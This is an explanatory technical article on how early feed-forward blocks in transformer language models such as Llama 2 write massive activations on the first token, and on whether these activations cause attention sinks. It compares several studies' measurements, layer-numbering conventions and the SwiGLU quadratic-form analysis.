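# How early feed-forward blocks create massive activations on the first token, and whether these cause attention sinks

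## Hidden states, massive activations and attention sinks

Massive activations and attention sinks are recurring patterns in large language models built on the transformer, the neural-network design behind most text-generating systems. A massive activation is a single number in the network's internal state that is orders of magnitude larger than the numbers around it. An attention sink is a piece of text, usually the first, that draws a large share of the model's attention even though its meaning doesn't explain why. The two tend to appear at the same position in the same models, and researchers disagree about why. Both matter to engineers because very large numbers make it hard to run a model at low numerical precision, and software that discards old text to save memory can ruin the model's output if it discards the sink.

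### Tokens, layers and blocks

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta and the standard test case in this field, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. An embedding table turns each token into a vector of d numbers (d = 4,096 in this model), which is the token's first hidden state. Each of the d coordinates is called a channel. Every later step adds to the hidden state, so researchers also call it the residual stream. After the last step, the model uses the hidden state at each position to predict the next token. Many models put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text, so "the first token" may be this marker or an ordinary word.

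The steps are of two kinds. An attention block moves information between tokens. A feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately, without looking at the others. One attention block followed by one feed-forward block makes a layer, and Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, hence 64 blocks. Like most current models it follows the pre-norm design, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write as

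H(i+1) = H(i) + F(RMSNorm(H(i)))

Here H(i) holds the hidden states that enter block i, one row per token, and F is what that block computes. The block takes a normalised copy of the hidden state as input but adds its output, without rescaling, to the original. Whatever one block adds therefore stays in the sum until a later block subtracts it. The original transformer normalised the sum itself after every block, so no entry could keep growing.

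RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each channel by a learned gain g:

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / √((h₁² + h₂² + … )/d)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. (Real implementations add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.) A matrix multiplication always follows, so we can fold the gain into that matrix and write √d · h/‖h‖. Doubling h doesn't change the result, so a block's output depends on the direction of the hidden state and not on its length. This makes enormous entries puzzling. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) point out in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that the size of a hidden state can affect the forward computation only indirectly.

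### The two formulas

An attention block runs several heads in parallel, 32 of them in Llama 2 7B. Each head has its own learned matrices and computes, from the normalised input X,

Q = X W_Q,  K = X W_K,  V = X W_V

A = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √dₕ + M),  O = A V

The rows of Q, K and V are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and dₕ is the length of a query or key (128 in this model). The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, or logit. The causal mask M adds zero to the scores of the current and earlier tokens and minus infinity to those of later ones, which shuts out the future. Softmax then exponentiates the scores in each row and divides by their sum, so that the weights in every row of A are non-negative and add up to exactly one. The head's output for a token is the average of the value vectors under those weights. A final matrix combines the outputs of all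 heads. (Llama models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, a detail the formula leaves out.)

Under the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, with a weight of one in every head, and it is the only token that every other token can attend to.

The feed-forward block in Llama-style models uses a form known as SwiGLU, with three matrices called gate, up and down:

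FFN(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)),  SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The gate and up matrices each expand the input from 4,096 to 11,008 numbers. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost as they are and sends large negative ones to nearly zero. The block multiplies the two expanded vectors entry by entry, and the down matrix brings the product back to 4,096 channels.

### What counts as a massive activation

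The term "massive activations" comes from Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. From here on, first names distinguish Mingjie Sun, who led that paper, from Shangwen Sun, who led the 2026 one. Mingjie Sun and colleagues count an entry of a hidden state as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the hidden state's median magnitude. In one hidden state of Llama 2 7B, the five largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802, 477 and 157, against a median of 0.2. The fifth is borderline, and they call their definition loose. In the hidden states for short sentences, which have about 40,000 entries, they found at most four massive ones. In the larger Llama 2 70B, single entries passed 15,000.

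Massive activations differ from the "outlier features" known from earlier work on low-precision arithmetic. An outlier feature is a channel with fairly large values at many tokens, whereas a massive activation is a single value in one channel at one token. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of which had massive activations.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues call the affected tokens spike tokens and the affected channels spike channels. They list five properties that recur across models and prompts, which the 2024 measurements illustrate well:

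1. Massive activations appear only in intermediate layers. In Llama 2 7B they arise in the second layer and hold nearly constant until about the thirtieth.
2. They appear in few channels, and the same ones for every input: 1415 and 2533 in Llama 2 7B, 2100 and 4743 in Llama 2 13B.
3. These channels spike together.
4. The ratios between them hardly change. Over 100 text sequences the two largest values in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 and −1,507, each with a standard deviation of about 5.5 per cent, which puts the ratio near 1.7 to 1.
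5. They appear at few tokens. In Llama 2 13B and GPT-2 only the first token has them. Llama 2 7B adds the first full stop or line break, and models such as Mistral 7B add further delimiters and some words of little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

### What counts as an attention sink

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) had named attention sinks a year earlier. A model that generates text keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, and to save memory it can keep only the most recent ones. Xiao, Tian and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. With the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rose to 5,158. With the first four tokens plus the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. When they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity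 was still only 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered much more than their content.

Their explanation is that softmax makes the attention weights in each row add up to one, so a token must put its attention somewhere even when nothing in the preceding text is relevant to it. Training can easily make the first tokens receive this excess attention because nearly all the other tokens can attend to them.

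To say how strong the effect is in a whole model, one needs a number. The usual one goes back to Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. In the version that Shangwen Sun and colleagues use, the first step is to average, for each head and each position k, the attention that the token there receives over a sequence of T tokens:

α(k) = (A(1,k) + A(2,k) + … + A(T,k)) / T

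A head is a sink head if some position in the first half of the sequence has α(k) above 0.3. The sink ratio is the share of sink heads across all layers, averaged over test sequences of T = 64 tokens. For comparison, a head that spread its attention evenly over the visible tokens would give the first token about 0.07 on average.

The threshold is a convention, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the best value. They found that the measure fell as sequences got longer, more steeply under stricter thresholds, and chose 0.3 as strict but not too sensitive to length. Fixing the sequence length T at 64 keeps comparisons fair. Their version of the measure tracks one chosen position, usually the first. It gave 92 per cent for Llama 2 7B and 99 per cent for Llama 3 8B on natural text, and 90 and 91 per cent on sequences of random tokens, which is further evidence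 against meaning as the cause. The 2026 version counts a sink anywhere in the first half of the sequence, so its figure for the same model and text must be at least as high.

Other definitions differ more. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, also requires that the token carry little information and that its total received attention exceed the average token's by a large factor, for example 1,000. Each row of A sums to one, so the average total is one, and a token in a 64-token sequence can receive at most 64, which is too little to pass the test with a factor of 1,000. Percentages of sinks from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same rule.

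### The same tokens, under different layer numbers

Xiao and colleagues averaged attention scores in Llama 2 7B over 256 short sentences. In layers 0 and 1, attention went mostly to nearby tokens, and in all later layers it went heavily to the first token. Mingjie Sun and colleagues then compared attention with the hidden states of the same model. They found that massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, and that from layer 3 on, attention goes mostly to the tokens that carry them. In their example, these were the first token and a later delimiter. The delimiter is important evidence because a sink at the start of the text could have many explanations, whereas this one was at a later position that also had massive activations.

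*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) later compared the size of the BOS token's hidden state with the share of sink heads, layer by layer in six models, and reported a correlation of 0.58. This correlation is moderate and varies widely between models. One outlier, Llama 3 8B, where nearly all layers have massive activations, lowers it.

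The two accounts of Llama 2 7B seem to disagree by a layer, but they describe the same place. One group counts layers from zero and the other from one. The word "block" causes more trouble still, because some papers use it for a whole layer. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, do so and start at zero, while Gu and colleagues do so and start at one. Under these conventions the feed-forward block that first writes the large values in Llama 2 7B goes by several names:

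| Source | What it counts | Starts at | Second layer's feed-forward block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shangwen Sun and colleagues | attention and feed-forward blocks separately | 1 | block 4 |
| Mingjie Sun and colleagues | layers | 1 | in layer 2 |
| Xiao and colleagues | layers | 0 | in layer 1 |
| Gu and colleagues | layers, called blocks | 1 | in block 2 |
| Mao and colleagues | layers, called blocks | 0 | in block 1 |

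In the first of these systems, attention blocks have odd numbers and feed-forward blocks have even numbers, so layer n (counting from one) consists of blocks 2n − 1 and 2n. Chen and colleagues number whole layers and use half steps, such as ℓ + 1/2, for the hidden state between a layer's attention block and its feed-forward block.

### The proposed chain and three readings of it

Shangwen Sun and colleagues give the fullest account of how massive activations could lead to attention sinks in a trained model. An early feed-forward block produces enormous values in a few channels at the first token. The residual sum carries these values through the middle layers until late blocks cancel them by adding opposite values. At each attention block in between, RMSNorm turns the first token's hidden state into nearly the same sparse vector, whatever the text. That vector produces a nearly fixed key,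 and heads whose queries lie close to this key give the first token most of their attention.

One can accept every step of this account and still disagree about whether the large values cause the sinks. The older and more common view is that they do. Mingjie Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations draw attention to their tokens, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues support this view with an experiment that removes the large values. More recently, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the large values to a single layer and found that sinks begin in the next one.

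Shangwen Sun and colleagues themselves draw a different conclusion from their chain. They hold that both phenomena result from the design and training of current models, above all from pre-norm, and that the two occur together largely as a by-product. Their evidence is a set of models, trained from scratch with altered designs, in which one phenomenon shrinks and the other stays. (The conference version of the paper has the shorter title *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*.)

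Chen and colleagues argue the reverse, that sinks cause the large values. This must happen during training, because within a single pass through the network, attention in the third layer comes too late to affect what the second layer has already written. Gradients, which determine how training adjusts each parameter, flow back along the attention weights and accumulate at a sink token, and a large hidden state damps them.

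The first and third views could both be true. A large value could produce the sink each time a trained model runs, even if training made that value large because of sinks. The second view conflicts more directly with the first, because it implies that a model can have sinks without any massive activations. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) argues that massive activations and sinks work together to keep tokens from mixing too much. This claim is about their function and could be true under any of the three views.

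## Where the large values are written and cancelled

To find where the large values come from, Shangwen Sun and colleagues recorded the hidden state after each block and the block's own output before the model adds it in. They did this for the three largest channels in models from Meta's Llama family and Alibaba's Qwen family. In Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B, the hidden-state curve rises sharply in the early blocks, stays nearly level for most of the depth and drops abruptly near the end. The block-output curve is low almost everywhere, with isolated peaks at one or two early blocks and at one or a few late ones.

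The early peaks come from the step-up blocks. Before these blocks, the first token's entries are about as large as any other token's. The late peaks come from the step-down blocks, whose outputs roughly match the massive activations in size but have the opposite sign.

### Why a value written once persists

If we apply the pre-norm rule block after block, each hidden state becomes a plain sum of the embedding and all the block outputs so far:

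H(i+1) = H(1) + F₁(RMSNorm(H(1))) + F₂(RMSNorm(H(2))) + … + Fᵢ(RMSNorm(H(i)))

RMSNorm rescales only the copy that a block reads, so the older terms in this sum keep their size. If block 4 adds 2,500 to a channel, that value is still there at block 60 unless other terms in the same channel add up to about −2,500.

In the spike channels, each block between the step-up and the step-down typically contributes two to three orders of magnitude less than the massive activation, or between 2.5 and 25 for an activation of 2,500. Llama 2 7B has 57 such blocks, and 57 contributions of 25 with the same sign would add up to 1,425, more than half the original value. Since the activation stays nearly constant across these blocks, most of the contributions must be near the lower end of the range or partly offset one another.

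An invented example at the scale of Llama 2 7B shows the large values from when they are written until they are cancelled. Channels A and B are spike channels, and channel C is ordinary.

| First token | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state before block 4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Block 4 adds | +2,500 | −1,470 | +0.2 |
| Hidden state after block 4 | 2,500.3 | −1,470.2 | 0.7 |
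| Blocks 5 to 61 add, in total | +45 | −20 | +3.1 |
| Hidden state before block 62 | 2,545.3 | −1,490.2 | 3.8 |
| Block 62 adds | −2,544 | +1,491 | −0.6 |
| Hidden state after block 62 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Block 62 adds another large term that offsets the first, rather than resetting the channels. The offset has to be fairly precise, because an error of one per cent in channel A would leave about 25 there, eight times the entry in channel C.

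### The positions, model by model

Shangwen Sun and colleagues list the step-up and step-down blocks of each model. As before, even-numbered blocks are feed-forward blocks and odd-numbered blocks are attention blocks.

| Model | Blocks | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
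| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

The step-up comes within the first fifth of the network in all six models, and the step-down within the last tenth. Llama 3 8B has the longest plateau relative to its depth. Its step-down is at block 64, the last block. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trace its large values to the feed-forward block of the first layer, which is block 2 in this numbering. When they removed that block's contribution to the BOS token, the length of the token's hidden state stayed within twice that of other tokens' hidden states.

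Every step-up block in the table is a feed-forward block, but in four of the six models the step-down blocks include an attention block, shown by an odd number in the last column. This is always the attention block of the model's last layer, and in Qwen3 14B it is the only step-down block.

An attention block can cancel the large values because the first token attends only to itself. The block's output at that position is a fixed linear function of the token's normalised hidden state, so the value and output matrices can turn a state dominated by the spike channels into its negative. In each head, however, a later token also receives the first token's value vector, multiplied by its attention weight on the first token. If later tokens gave the first token half of their attention in the cancelling heads, they would receive half of the cancelling vector despite having no large values to cancel.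 These heads are therefore probably not sink heads. That would fit the observation by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues that, in roughly the last 15 per cent of depth, heads shift from the first token to sharply local patterns, such as attending to the current or previous token.

### An earlier localisation by another method

Two years before this table, Cancedda (2024) had traced the large vector to a single block. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* set out to find which directions in the hidden state matter for the predicted word, not to find large channels. An unembedding matrix turns the final hidden state into one score per vocabulary token, and a singular value decomposition ranks hidden-state directions by how strongly this matrix responds to them. Cancedda called the weakest five per cent "dark" because a signal there barely changes the scores. In Llama 2 13B, which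 has 5,120 channels, this makes 256 directions.

Cancedda then ran 405 English prompts (13,268 tokens) through the model, removed parts of the spectrum from the output of one feed-forward block at a time, and measured the prediction error. Filtering the blocks in layers 0 and 3 raised the error far more than filtering any of the others. For layer 3, the error stayed high until the filter kept the darkest five per cent of the spectrum, the directions that hardly affect the output scores, so the block's output in those directions matters for prediction.

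Tracing the length of the BOS token's hidden state showed that the feed-forward block in layer 3 adds a very long, almost entirely dark vector, which remains there until the last few layers.

Cancedda counts layers from zero, so layer 3 is the fourth layer and its feed-forward block is block 8, as in the table. In Llama 2 7B, the corresponding block is in layer 1, which makes it block 4, again matching the table. The two studies also agree about the end of the plateau. In Cancedda's account, feed-forward blocks and attention heads erase the vector together, and the table lists one block of each kind, 78 and 79, for the first model. Because the studies started from different questions and used different measurements, their agreement makes the location in the Llama 2 models about as secure as any finding in this field.

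### One layer or several

Shi and colleagues call the layer where the large values first appear the Massive Emergence Layer, and they find one in each of ten models. In that layer, the feed-forward block makes the first token's values several hundred times larger than in the previous layer. Which layer it is doesn't depend on the text. In Qwen3-4B, it was the same for mathematics problems, commonsense questions, logic puzzles and open-ended continuations, at lengths from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000.

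Their positions mostly agree with the block table if they count layers from one. They place the layer at 7 in Qwen3 8B (block 14) and at 4 in Qwen2.5 7B (block 8). But Shangwen Sun and colleagues list a second step-up block for Qwen2.5 7B, block 10, which is in the next layer, so the "single layer" is only the first of two in that model.

The findings for the Llama 3 generation are harder to reconcile. Shi and colleagues found that massive activations emerge at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B and at layer 7 in its instruction-tuned version, whereas Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that they emerge in the first layer of Llama 3 8B. These are different checkpoints (saved versions of a model), and the first layer with unusually large values may not be the layer where they grow fastest. Neither paper resolves the difference, so until someone applies one criterion to all three checkpoints, it is safer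 to say that the large values are written early in these models than to name a particular layer.

In some models, the large values clearly don't come from a single write. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that Pythia 410M, a small research model, and Qwen2 7B build them up in more than one stage. They tracked how strongly one direction dominated a text's hidden states. Removing the feed-forward contribution at any one stage only partly undid this dominance, while removing it at all stages undid it completely. If Qwen2 7B has two stages, they would resemble the two step-up blocks of its successor, Qwen2.5 7B. Llama 2 70B may be another case, since Cancedda found two feed-forward blocks there, in layers 2 and 8, with a similar tendency to write dark signals.

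Google's Gemma 2 2B builds its large values gradually, possibly because it normalises each block's output before adding it to the hidden state. Before the learned gain, no entry of a normalised vector with d channels can exceed √d, which is 64 for 4,096 channels. A block under this limit can hardly add a value in the thousands in one step, but the outputs of many blocks can still sum to a large value.

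### Models that write and cancel repeatedly

An ordinary transformer writes the large values once and cancels them at the end, so it is hard to tell what the timing depends on. Hybrid models make it possible to distinguish the possible causes because they use full attention in only some layers. The other layers use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing every token with every earlier one.

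Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, tracked the main sink token through such models. When only one layer in twelve had full attention, the token's largest entry peaked just before each full-attention layer and fell afterwards. They tested five kinds of linear attention at two model sizes on 500 texts. In at least 99.4 per cent of cases, the highest value in a run of linear layers came in the layer directly before full attention.

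The values drop less between peaks when full attention is more frequent. Su and colleagues measured the value remaining in the linear-attention layers between two peaks as a percentage of the lower peak. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model with Gated DeltaNet layers (one of the five kinds), it was 18 per cent with full attention in every twelfth layer, 27 per cent in every sixth and 78 per cent in every third. Full attention in every layer produces the familiar plateau.

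This is a correlation across designs, but Su and colleagues also trained 340-million-parameter models that differed only in whether their single full-attention layer was early, in the middle or late. The peak moved with that layer. This suggests that the location of the write depends on where the model will next use full attention, rather than being fixed in the early layers, but it doesn't show that the large values are necessary for the sinks. Su and colleagues describe the isolated peaks as a local cycle of writing, sinking and cancelling, and they interpret the plateau as the same cycle with a delayed cancellation. On this reading, an ordinary transformer keeps the large values through its middle layers because there is always another full-attention layer ahead.

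### How and why the values fall

A feed-forward step-down block seems to work like a step-up block with the sign reversed. In Llama 2 7B, Shangwen Sun and colleagues found unusually strong weights for the spike channels in both kinds of block and in no others. (The next section explains what these weights compute.)

The late blocks can also cancel the large values easily if every text begins with the BOS token. The causal mask then makes that token's hidden state at each depth the same in every text, so the blocks can learn to subtract a constant. Cancellation is harder for later spike tokens and for first tokens that are ordinary words. The large values in Llama 2 7B vary by about 5.5 per cent from text to text, or about 140 for the largest, and a step-down block receives a normalised copy that doesn't directly show their size. To cancel the values fully, the block would have to adjust its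 output according to how small the other channels have become after normalisation.

Cancellation explains only part of the levelling at the end. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the length of the BOS token's hidden state with the average length of the other tokens' hidden states. Near the end, the ratio drops from more than 1,000 to less than 10, mostly because the other tokens' hidden states grow. This growth starts at around 40 to 60 per cent of depth, while the BOS length either levels off or declines. The abrupt fall in the block-by-block curves is compatible with this, because those curves follow only the three largest channels, while the length covers all channels. Cancedda also found that the late blocks of Llama 2 13B erase the large vector and then replace it with another, which encodes the model's prediction for the first word of a text. The hidden state can therefore stay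 fairly long after its spike channels have shrunk.

Shi and colleagues report that massive activations reappear on the first token in the last two layers, an apparent rise that they leave unexplained. It may well be the cancellation itself, because they plot the lengths of vectors. Length has no sign, so an output that cancels a large value looks the same as one that writes it. In Qwen3 8B, a close relative of their main test model, the step-down blocks 70 and 72 are the feed-forward blocks of the last two layers.

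The replacement vector that Cancedda found suggests why training produces a step-down. The model must also predict a next token at the first position, and the final hidden state passes through one more RMSNorm before the unembedding matrix. In the example above, without block 62, this normalisation would reduce channel C from 3.8 to about 0.08. With the large values gone and the other channels also around 3, channel C would be about 1 after normalisation. If the large values remained, the model would have little ability to express a prediction at the first position.

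The positions in the table support this explanation for some models. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, the whole step-down happens in the last layer and no attention block follows it, so it can affect only the prediction at the spike token's own position. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest broader benefits, including better numerical stability and more influence for ordinary tokens in the late layers. The second benefit is possible only where attention blocks follow the step-down.

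None of these studies disables a step-down block. The closest evidence is Cancedda's filtering of one feed-forward block at a time. Filtering layers 0 and 3 had much larger effects than filtering any other layer, which suggests that filtering the late feed-forward block that helps with the cancelling did comparatively little harm to the average prediction. But the average covers about 33 tokens per prompt, so it would largely hide damage confined to the first position, and the attention block in the last layer could still do part of the cancelling. Qwen2.5 14B would be a better test case. Its step-down begins at block 90 of 96, with three attention blocks still to come, so one could remove the cancelling outputs at the first token and see whether predictions at later positions change.

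## How a feed-forward block produces the large output

If the learned gain is folded into the matrices that follow, the input to a step-up block always has length √d, which is 64 in Llama 2 7B. Yet block 4 of that model produces an entry of about 2,500 at the first token and nothing unusual at most other tokens. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trace this to the multiplication inside SwiGLU, which makes the block's output grow with the square of the input's component along one direction. They therefore call the block a "directional quadratic amplifier". Mao and colleagues dispute an assumption in this derivation and argue that a single input channel determines whether the block produces the large output, though the two accounts have more in common than this dispute suggests.

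### From SwiGLU to a quadratic form

We can treat each of the 11,008 numbers in the block's expanded vector as the value of one neuron. Neuron i has a row aᵢ in the gate matrix, a row bᵢ in the up matrix and a column in the down matrix. For a normalised input x, its value is

zᵢ = SiLU(aᵢ·x) (bᵢ·x)

The down matrix then adds up the neurons. If Dₖᵢ is its entry for output channel k and neuron i, the block's output in channel k is

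yₖ = Σᵢ Dₖᵢ zᵢ

Shangwen Sun and colleagues now assume that, for spike tokens, SiLU acts almost as the identity, which means that it returns nearly what it receives. This is accurate for large positive numbers (SiLU(5) is 4.97), rough for small ones (SiLU(1) is 0.73) and wrong for negative ones (SiLU(−5) is −0.03). Under the assumption, each neuron becomes a plain product of two linear functions of the input:

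yₖ ≈ Σᵢ Dₖᵢ (aᵢ·x)(bᵢ·x) = xᵀUₖx,  with Uₖ = Σᵢ Dₖᵢ aᵢbᵢᵀ

Here aᵢbᵢᵀ is the d × d matrix of products of each entry of aᵢ with each entry of bᵢ. The expression xᵀUₖx is a quadratic form, a sum of products of pairs of input entries, weighted by the entries of Uₖ. Each output channel has its own Uₖ, which one can compute from the model's parameters without running the model on any text.

These matrices are the "unusually strong weights" mentioned in the previous section for Llama 2 7B. Shangwen Sun and colleagues measured each matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In Llama 3 8B, the norms are unusually large for channels 788, 1384 and 4062, where the massive activations also appear.

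### One dominant direction

A large norm alone doesn't tell us which inputs a channel amplifies. For that, we first replace Uₖ by its symmetric part,

Sₖ = ½(Uₖ + Uₖᵀ)

This changes nothing in the output, because xᵀUₖx is a single number and therefore equal to its own transpose. But a symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … and perpendicular eigenvectors s₁, s₂, … of length one, so we can write the output as a sum of squares:

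yₖ ≈ λ₁(s₁·x)² + λ₂(s₂·x)² + …

For the spike channels of Llama 2 7B, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than all the others. Other channels have no such outlier. Keeping only the dominant eigenvalue λ and its eigenvector s, and using the fact that x has length √d, we get

yₖ ≈ λ(s·x)² = λ(√d cos θ)² = λ d cos² θ

where θ is the angle between the input and s, the trigger direction. (The March 2026 preprint prints the last expression as λ√d cos θ. This is a slip, since the line before it has the square.) The difference is important. An input in a random direction has a cos² θ of 1/d on average, so it produces an output of about λ. Perfect alignment produces λd, which is 4,096 times as much in Llama 2 7B. Without the square, the gap would be only about 64-fold.

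The single dominant eigenvalue has a simple origin. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that, for the spike channels, the down matrix has anomalously large entries at certain neurons, and that the gate and up rows of these neurons are highly collinear, meaning that they point along nearly the same line. Suppose one neuron i supplies nearly all of Uₖ, and let ρ be the cosine between its two rows. Then Sₖ has just two non-zero eigenvalues:

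λ = ½ Dₖᵢ ‖aᵢ‖ ‖bᵢ‖ (ρ ± 1)

If the rows are perpendicular (ρ = 0), the two eigenvalues are equal in size and opposite in sign, and the channel has no single preferred direction. If the rows are parallel (ρ = 1), one eigenvalue is zero and the other is the largest possible for rows of those lengths, with an eigenvector along their common direction. The neuron then multiplies two projections of the input onto the same line, which produces the square.

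Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that the spike channels share nearly the same trigger direction, and the formula also suggests why. If the same neuron writes to all of them, its two rows fix the direction for every channel, and the channels differ only in the factor Dₖᵢ. The example below uses invented eigenvalues of 2.5 and −1.47, chosen to give values like those of Llama 2 7B.

| cos θ | Output in channel A | Output in channel B |
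|---|---|---|
| 0.016 (typical of a random direction) | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.1 | 102 | −60 |
| 0.3 | 922 | −542 |
| 0.5 | 2,560 | −1,505 |

This accounts for four of the five properties listed at the start. Massive activations appear in few channels because few channels have a large eigenvalue. They appear together because all these channels respond to the same direction, s. Their ratios hardly change because cos² θ is a common factor and cancels, leaving only the ratio of the eigenvalues. They appear at few tokens because few inputs point close enough to s. The next section covers how the first token's input comes to point in this direction. The fifth property is that massive activations appear only in the middle layers. This is because the hidden state is additive, so the large values persist until the step-down removes them.

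Because the output scales with the square of cos θ, a small percentage change in cos θ changes the output by about twice that percentage. If the step-up block were the only source of the 5.5 per cent variation between texts in Llama 2 7B, the alignment, cos θ, would vary by only about 2.7 per cent.

The formula wrongly gives the same output for x and −x, because squaring removes the sign. The real block amplifies an input only when aᵢ·x is positive. If the input points away from the gate row, aᵢ·x is negative, SiLU returns almost zero, and the neuron contributes almost nothing.

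### Where the near-identity assumption fails

Mao and colleagues tested the assumption on six models. They gave each model random five-token sequences with no BOS token. For the first token, they compared the vector of all gate values before and after SiLU. If SiLU acted as the identity, the cosine between the two vectors and the ratio of their lengths would both be 1.

| Model | Cosine | Length ratio |
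|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

If a vector's gate values were large and positive as often as negative, SiLU would keep the positive half, and both measures would be about 0.71. Ministral is only slightly above this. In QwQ and Qwen2.5, most of the vector is negative, and SiLU removes about 98 per cent of its squared length.

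Mao and colleagues conclude that only Llama 2 7B approximately meets the condition. A looser threshold could also include the DeepSeek model (a Llama model further trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1), which comes fairly close, but no reasonable threshold would include the two Qwen-family models. The spectra and norms that Shangwen Sun and colleagues use to support the quadratic form come from Llama models, where the assumption works best. The dominant eigenvalue is therefore well supported for Llama but a conjecture for Qwen.

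The failure does less damage to the square law itself, because the test covers all the neurons in the block, while the large output comes from only a handful. A neuron with a strongly negative gate value contributes almost nothing, and one with a large positive gate value still contributes nearly (aᵢ·x)(bᵢ·x). If we drop the neurons with strongly negative gate values from the sum that defines Uₖ, the output is again approximately a quadratic form, provided that the neurons producing the large output have large positive gate values. But we can no longer compute Uₖ from the weights alone, because which neurons we drop depends on the input.

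### A single input channel as the switch

Mao and colleagues avoid this problem by examining what the block does when one input channel has a very large value. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 2,048 channels and 8,192 neurons per feed-forward block, the step-up block is block 4. In one of their random sequences, the first token was the Czech word "stejně". Its input to this block had a value of 8.81 in channel 894 and less than 2 in absolute value in every other channel. The other four tokens had values between −0.76 and 1.03 in channel 894. Only the first token came out with massive activations. They call channel 894 the massive activation gating channel.

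Their Theorem 4.1 describes the limit. Let the input have the value t in channel c and any fixed values in the other channels. As t grows towards plus infinity, the block's output vector approaches

y = t² y* + o(t²),  with y* = Σᵢ αᵢωᵢ

where o(t²) stands for terms that grow more slowly than t², and ωᵢ is column i of the down matrix, scaled to length one. The coefficient αᵢ depends only on the weights:

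αᵢ = aᵢ(c) bᵢ(c) ‖Dᵢ‖ if aᵢ(c) > 0, and αᵢ = 0 otherwise

Here aᵢ(c) and bᵢ(c) are the gate and up weights that neuron i gives to channel c, and ‖Dᵢ‖ is the length of column i before scaling.

The proof starts from the gate value of neuron i, which is t·aᵢ(c) plus a constant from the other channels. For large t, SiLU leaves this value almost unchanged if aᵢ(c) is positive and reduces it to nearly zero if aᵢ(c) is negative. The up value is t·bᵢ(c) plus another constant, so the product of the two grows as t²·aᵢ(c)bᵢ(c). This product then scales the neuron's column of the down matrix. As t goes to minus infinity, the same argument applies to the neurons with negative aᵢ(c), so the output is a different mixture of columns, which is why each model's gating channel works in only one direction.

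The theorem holds for any channel of any SwiGLU block, but channel 894 is special because of the columns it selects. Mao and colleagues computed the coefficients αᵢ for each of the 2,048 input channels. For channel 894, a single neuron, 1417, accounted for 99.98 per cent of the sum of their squares, a higher concentration than for any other channel. The limiting output y* therefore points only about 0.3 degrees away from column 1417 of the down matrix. That column's few large entries are in the channels where the massive activations appear.

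The massive activations in this model reach about 400 when the first token's t is 8.81, so under the square law the output is roughly 5.2t². The largest t among the other tokens, 1.03, would then produce about 5.5, whereas a linear rule would give 47. The figure of 5.5 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because at t ≈ 1 the other channels matter as much as this one and the theorem no longer applies. Halving the first token's t would reduce its output to about 100, the 2024 threshold for a massive activation.

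Mao and colleagues tested whether it matters which channel holds the large entry by feeding the block artificial inputs. They drew every entry from a Pareto distribution, which occasionally produces very large values, and gave it a random sign. They then swapped the largest value into a chosen channel. The block produced massive activations when that channel was 894, but not when it was 0 or 1742. Since these inputs have no meaning and weren't produced by earlier layers, the response must come from the block's own weights.

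Mao and colleagues also varied the distribution's shape parameter from 5 (few extreme values) to 1 (many), and the largest output rose from about 40 to about 400. Under the square law, a tenfold rise in output requires the input value to rise about 3.2-fold. The largest of 2,048 raw draws typically rises far more, from about 5 at shape 5 to around 3,000 at shape 1. The inputs were presumably rescaled first, so the test is good evidence for the channel's identity but weak evidence for the exponent.

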